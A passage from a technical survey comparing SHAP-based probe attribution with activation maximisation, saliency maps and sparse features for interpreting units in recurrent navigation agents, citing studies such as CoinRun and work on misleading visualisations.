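They also erased the memory of chosen channels while letting the agent recompute them from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry plans lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of those 59 lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels outside that group lowered it by 10.5%. The plan depends on many channels, and no small group holds all of it.

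Directions can be redundant too. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks, including GRUs, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Removing a probe's direction from the hidden state disabled that probe, but in almost every case a new probe trained on the altered state was as accurate as before. Jiang explains this with a state that stores the same value twice, like the copied units discussed earlier.

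Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance. Deleting these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained networks by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The same procedure would work for a SHAP ranking. A researcher could remove the top 10 units, refit the trees, rank the remaining units, and repeat until the probe does no better than its baseline. The number of rounds would measure how widely the concept is spread across the agent's units.

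### Learned sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are an alternative to single units and probe directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. SHAP could rank these features the same way it ranks units if the probe were trained on the features' activations.

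No study appears to have done this for a human concept. *MinShap* (2026), a method based on Shapley values for finding redundant inputs, comes close. It measures a sparse feature's importance by how much the model's own prediction changes when the feature joins a coalition of others. It assumes that a feature adding almost nothing to a small coalition will also add almost nothing to a larger one. *MinShap* considers this plausible for sparse features because their effects roughly add up. The assumption would fail for the earlier pair of units that predict visibility only when one is high and the other low, since neither adds anything alone.

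*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that different sparse features can cover different parts of the same concept. For example, one feature might respond to bowls on tables and another to bowls on shelves. A SHAP ranking would then split the credit for "bowl in view" between them, just as it does with units.

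## Gradient-based visualisation of units, and how it differs from SHAP

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, builds an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen unit's activation as high as possible. A person then looks at the image and guesses what the unit responds to. This method needs no labels, whereas SHAP starts with a labelled concept and ranks units by how much they matter for predicting it.

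### Climbing the gradient

The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The simplest way to see what excites a unit is to collect the images in a dataset that activate it most, but then someone has to decide how many to keep and what they have in common. Erhan and colleagues searched over all possible images instead:

x* = arg max<sub>‖x‖ = ρ</sub> h<sub>i</sub>(x)

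Here x is the list of pixel values, h<sub>i</sub>(x) is the activation of unit i, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If ‖x‖ were not fixed at ρ, a more extreme version of the same image could often raise the activation further.

For a unit in the first layer, the problem has an exact solution. Before any non-linear function, such a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image is a scaled copy of its weights. With two pixels, weights of 3 and 4, and ρ = 1, the best pixel values are 0.6 and 0.8, which give an activation of 5. Deeper units have no such formula, so the search proceeds in steps:

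1. Choose a unit and freeze the network's weights.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then rescale the image to length ρ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops rising.

As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this resembles ordinary training, except that the input changes and the weights don't.

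Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, so a different starting point might give a different image. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was built for. But these were small networks, with inputs of at most 28 by 28 pixels.

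### Keeping the image natural

In a large image classifier, plain gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but never occurs in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. To avoid it, researchers add a regulariser, which favours images with a more natural structure. It can take the form of a penalty:

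x* = arg max<sub>x</sub> [h<sub>i</sub>(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olah and colleagues group the regularisers that researchers tried between 2009 and 2017 into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, either through R(x) or by blurring the image at each step. They also weaken genuine edges.
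- Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it excites the unit in many positions.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images from a second network trained to produce realistic ones. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, obtained images this way that "look almost real". The drawback is that a realistic detail may come from the second network and not from the unit.

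Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also adjusted the image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which reduced the noise further.

Searching a dataset for the images that most activate a unit acts as the strongest regulariser, since every result is a real image. But real images contain misleading correlations. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to. An optimised image could contain only eyes.

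A single optimised image can also mislead. One image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, using an objective that also favoured differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, but they all shared a fur texture. The real images that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single concept described it.

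### Saliency maps and gradient attribution

Researchers also call two other methods gradient-based. Neither creates a new image.

| Method | Gradient of | With respect to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | A unit's activation | Pixels, which change at every step | A new image |
| Saliency map | An output or a unit's activation | Pixels of one given frame | A score for each pixel |
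| Gradient attribution to units | An output | Hidden units at one given time step | A score for each unit |

A saliency map shows which pixels in a frame the output is most sensitive to. If a navigation agent turns left, the map might highlight a doorway, but it doesn't show which units carried the information about the doorway.

Gradient attribution to units is the closest of the three to SHAP, because it also gives every unit a number. One version applies integrated gradients to a hidden layer:

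A<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂F/∂a<sub>i</sub>](αa) dα

Here a is the list of activations, F is the output to explain, and α scales all the activations together from zero to their current values. The scores add up to F(a) − F(0), much as SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Agents like those in iSEE have a linear final layer, so a unit's score for an action is its activation times its weight for that action. This score measures the unit's direct effect on what the agent does now, while SHAP on a probe measures the unit's effect on the probe's prediction of a concept.

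### Why gradients fail on a tree probe

A researcher could apply gradient attribution to the probe instead of the agent. This gives the same values as interventional SHAP for a linear probe if the baseline is the mean hidden state, but it gives nothing useful for the boosted trees in iSEE.

Suppose a probe consists of one tree, which outputs 1 if unit 10 is above 0.3 and −1 otherwise. If the unit is at 0.5, a small change leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere else too, except at 0.3, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because it averages these zeros along the path from 0 to 0.5, even though the output rises by 2. More trees add more jumps, but the output stays flat between them.

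SHAP compares outputs, so it doesn't require a slope. If unit 10 is below 0.3 in half of the background states, the probe's average output is 0, and the unit's SHAP value at this time step is 1 − 0 = 1.

The same flatness prevents gradient ascent from visualising a tree probe's concept. With a linear probe, the gradient passes from the probe's output through the hidden state to the pixels, so gradient ascent can build an image that the probe rates as highly as possible for "target visible". That image would reflect all the units the probe uses, not just one.

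### Units that depend on a history of frames

In a recurrent agent, a unit has no single preferred image. Its activation at step T depends on every frame so far, the goal g and the initial hidden state. With the initial state fixed, the objective becomes:

(x<sub>1</sub>*, …, x<sub>T</sub>*) = arg max h<sub>T,i</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>; g)

The search is much larger than for one image. At 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for ResNet18, 20 frames contain about 3 million values. Each frame should also show what the agent would see after one movement from the previous one, but nothing in the objective requires this. A bowl could appear in one frame and a different room in the next, and a penalty on flicker would not make the geometry consistent.

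Gradients with respect to early frames can also be very weak. A GRU unit moves a fraction z of the way towards a new value at each step, so its direct dependence on its own value k steps earlier shrinks as (1 − z)<sup>k</sup>. With z = 0.5, about one millionth remains after 20 steps. Other units may carry the information for longer, but the optimiser would have to find early frames that influence the unit through them.

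Alternatively, the researcher can fix the hidden state at step T − 1 and optimise only the last frame. This is easier, but the result depends on which earlier state the researcher chose. It also shows only what changes the unit at the last step, not what the unit stores from earlier frames. If z stays at 0.01 whatever the frame contains, one frame can change the unit's activation by at most 0.02, because the previous activation and the new value both lie between −1 and 1.

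Agents that receive a few frames at once are an intermediate case. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) started from noise and optimised stacks of four game screens, with small random shifts as the main regulariser. But *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) found that directly optimising the input to an Atari agent gave results far from any real game state, even with sophisticated regularisers, so it used a learned generator instead.

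For a navigation agent, it may be better to search the recordings for the time steps where a unit is most active and replay the frames that led up to them, so that every scene is one the simulator can produce. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) describes similar work on recurrent networks that read text one character at a time, where the most activating passages showed units responding to patterns such as quoted text.

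### Point-by-point comparison with SHAP

| | Activation maximisation | SHAP on a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of inquiry | From a unit to an input | From a concept to units |
| Labels | None | Needed at every recorded time step |
| Result | An image or a sequence | A number for each unit at each time step |
| Units considered | One at a time, or one chosen direction | All of them, with credit shared |
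| Low and negative activations | Missed unless the researcher also minimises | Covered by signed values |
| Main failure modes | Unreal inputs, or only one of several things the unit responds to | Credit that depends on the probe, its value function and duplicate units |

Dwivedi and colleagues give one reason for preferring numbers, which is that it is hard to quantify how strongly a unit is associated with a concept from its preferred image. Two people may also describe the same image differently, whereas SHAP gives an exact ranking of the units.

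Activation maximisation treats each unit separately, which helps when units duplicate each other. TreeSHAP assigns zero importance to a copy that the trees never split on, but activation maximisation would probably produce similar images for both units and so reveal the copy. It could also help interpret a unit that SHAP ranks highly only because the probe uses it to cancel noise. If that unit tracks turning speed, for example, its optimised sequence should show rapid turning whether or not a target is present.

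Visualisation works poorly for nearly constant units, such as iSEE's unit 311. Gradient ascent might find an input that pushes such a unit far outside its usual range. The image would then show what triggers a response that the agent never has in an ordinary room.

Gradient-based visualisation also takes more computation than fitting an iSEE probe. At 2,560 steps per image, visualising all 512 units would take about 1.3 million forward and backward passes through the network, and using sequences of 20 frames would mean processing 20 times as many frames. Fitting a probe takes only seconds, although collecting the labels requires a simulator that tracks the concept.

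### The CoinRun agent and varied training levels

The most detailed test of visualisation on a trained agent, published in 2020, used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates a new level every time. The researchers chose a convolutional agent without memory so they would not have to visualise several frames at once.

Gradient-based visualisation worked only for the first layer, and deeper layers gave featureless clouds of colour. The researchers varied the random shifts, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives, and retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, all without noticeable improvement. They suspect the agent recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels. Such shortcuts work in the game but give unpredictable results on the much wider range of images that gradient ascent explores.

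Real screenshots worked much better. The researchers combined channels into fewer directions and looked at the parts of screenshots that activated each direction most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or the ends of platforms.

The researchers also used integrated gradients to attribute the agent's estimate of future reward to a hidden layer, and found a direction in that layer that responded to buzzsaws. They then edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored this direction. The edited agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its losses to enemies did not increase. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the edited agent must still have been detecting some buzzsaws in another way.

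The researchers also trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of each agent's features they could interpret. For each number of levels, the table shows the average across two agents and both judges.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
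| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The researchers propose that interpretable features form only when training is varied enough at the relevant level of detail. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but draws them from a small set of pictures, which could explain why objects were interpretable in screenshots while gradient ascent on pixels failed. They call the idea highly unproven. The judgements of which features were interpretable were subjective and not fully blind. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge could interpret 52.5% of the features and the other only 8.75%.

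A navigation agent trained in a few rooms might have the same problem. Its units could respond to room-specific details that match no named concept, and SHAP would then spread the credit for predicting any concept over units that each fit it poorly.

### Whether the images help people

A clear image of what activates a unit is useful only if it helps someone predict the unit's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of Inception V1, an image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people reference images that strongly or weakly activated a channel, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

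People were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images made by the method of Olah and colleagues. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. When they saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation, so predicting smaller differences would probably be harder.

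Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a harder task that might have favoured synthetic images. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different square in each of two copies. People had to say which copy would activate the channel more. This required knowing which part of the photograph caused the response, not just what usually appears with it.

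Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible gave 63%. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but had no clear advantage over the other reference images in showing causes.

Neither experiment included SHAP. In a comparable test for an agent, one group could be told that a unit ranks first for predicting target visibility and that high values push the prediction towards "visible". Another group would see the frames that most activate the unit. Both groups would then see two frames and predict which one activates the unit more. Comparing their accuracy would show which explanation is more useful.

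### Networks altered to give misleading images

A visualisation can also show something unrelated to what a unit normally responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a doughnut under activation maximisation. They added a small classifier that separated photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The new unit copied the activation of an existing feather unit when the classifier detected a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit when it detected a synthetic image.

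Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception V1, so that visualising each unit produced another unit's image. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second experiment, they altered another classifier so that visualising any of the 512 units in one layer produced almost the same image, with no change in accuracy. The method relied on synthetic images activating units far more strongly than photographs do.

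Nobody is likely to have tampered with a navigation agent in this way, but unaltered networks have a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception V1 processed photographs of a class and synthetic images for the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes. They were more similar only in the later layers.

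Two units can also have identical visualisations but respond differently to other images. Suppose both units give their highest output, 1, for the same picture of a bowl and their lowest, 0, for the same blank wall. The first might give 0.9 for most other bowls and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong further knowledge of a function, its highest and lowest points are not enough to predict reliably whether a new input will give a high or a low value.

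They recommend using visualisation to explore, not to confirm. Interventional SHAP has a milder form of the same weakness, because it runs the probe on mixtures of hidden states that the agent may never produce. But each SHAP value also depends on the probe's output for a recorded state, and a researcher can check the probe against labels from unseen episodes.

### Units that respond to absent concepts

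Maximising a unit shows what raises its activation, but some units encode the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines these as units whose activation falls when the concept is added to an input. A network can build such a unit from a steady positive input and a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept. The image that maximises the unit will then leave out the concept.

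Hesse and colleagues address this by minimising the activation as well. To test the remedy, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the last main layer of a classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The table shows the average activation for two classifiers.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
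| From the most activating images | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches suppressed the channels much more than random patches did, so covering part of the image does not explain the effect. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. Some channels encoded both the presence of one dog breed's features and the absence of a similar breed's, which would help the classifier tell the two breeds apart.

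This matters for iSEE because high values of unit 477 push the visibility probe towards "not visible". An image that maximises the unit might show a wall, a floor or any other scene without the target, and a person could easily conclude that the unit detects walls. A SHAP beeswarm plot shows the unit's relation to visibility directly. Swapping the labels "visible" and "not visible" should reverse the signs of the SHAP values but leave the ranking unchanged.

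GRU units make the problem worse because they range from −1 to 1. Hesse and colleagues warn that when a unit can be positive or negative, it is unclear whether a high or a low value means that a feature is present. A researcher who visualises GRU units therefore needs to look at both extremes.

Saliency maps can also miss absences, since they score only pixels in the frame. If an agent keeps searching because no bowl is in view, the map can highlight the wall but not the missing bowl. Hesse and colleagues showed the consequences with a skin-lesion classifier whose training data had a coloured patch in every benign image. After being trained not to use the patch as evidence for "benign", the classifier still used its absence as evidence for "malignant". When they moved the patches to the malignant images, the classifier's accuracy was 41%. Penalising both uses raised accuracy to 59%.

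### Concepts that nobody thought to label

SHAP can rank units only for concepts that someone has already labelled. If a unit tracks an unlabelled concept, it may appear unimportant, or it may rank highly for a labelled concept that is correlated with the unlabelled one. Visualising the unit can suggest what the unlabelled concept is.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied activation maximisation to agents that control simulated robot arms. Some agents had trained in scenes with a fixed appearance, and others in scenes whose appearance varied. In the first group, many second-layer filters responded most strongly to plain red, the colour of the target. In the second group, filters responded to more structured red and blue patterns. Probing only for "target visible" might have given good results in both groups without showing that the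 first relied on colour.

Generated images can also show that an agent lacks a concept. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* trained a driving agent among careful pedestrians, then generated scenes in which the agent expected little future reward. None showed the car about to hit a person, and the paper concludes that the agent did not recognise this danger.

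The CoinRun researchers found something similar using real screenshots. The direction that responded to coins also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that shows the agent is moving right at full speed. A list of concepts limited to objects would not have included the square.

In iSEE, the best place to look for unlabelled concepts is among the units that ranked low for every concept the agents had learned. The PointNav ablations suggest that at least some of these units matter. A researcher could replay the time steps where each unit's activation is highest and lowest, and look for a common property that the simulator can label. They could then test the guess by training a new probe and evaluating it on unseen episodes, and use SHAP to check whether the unit that prompted the guess ranks near the top.
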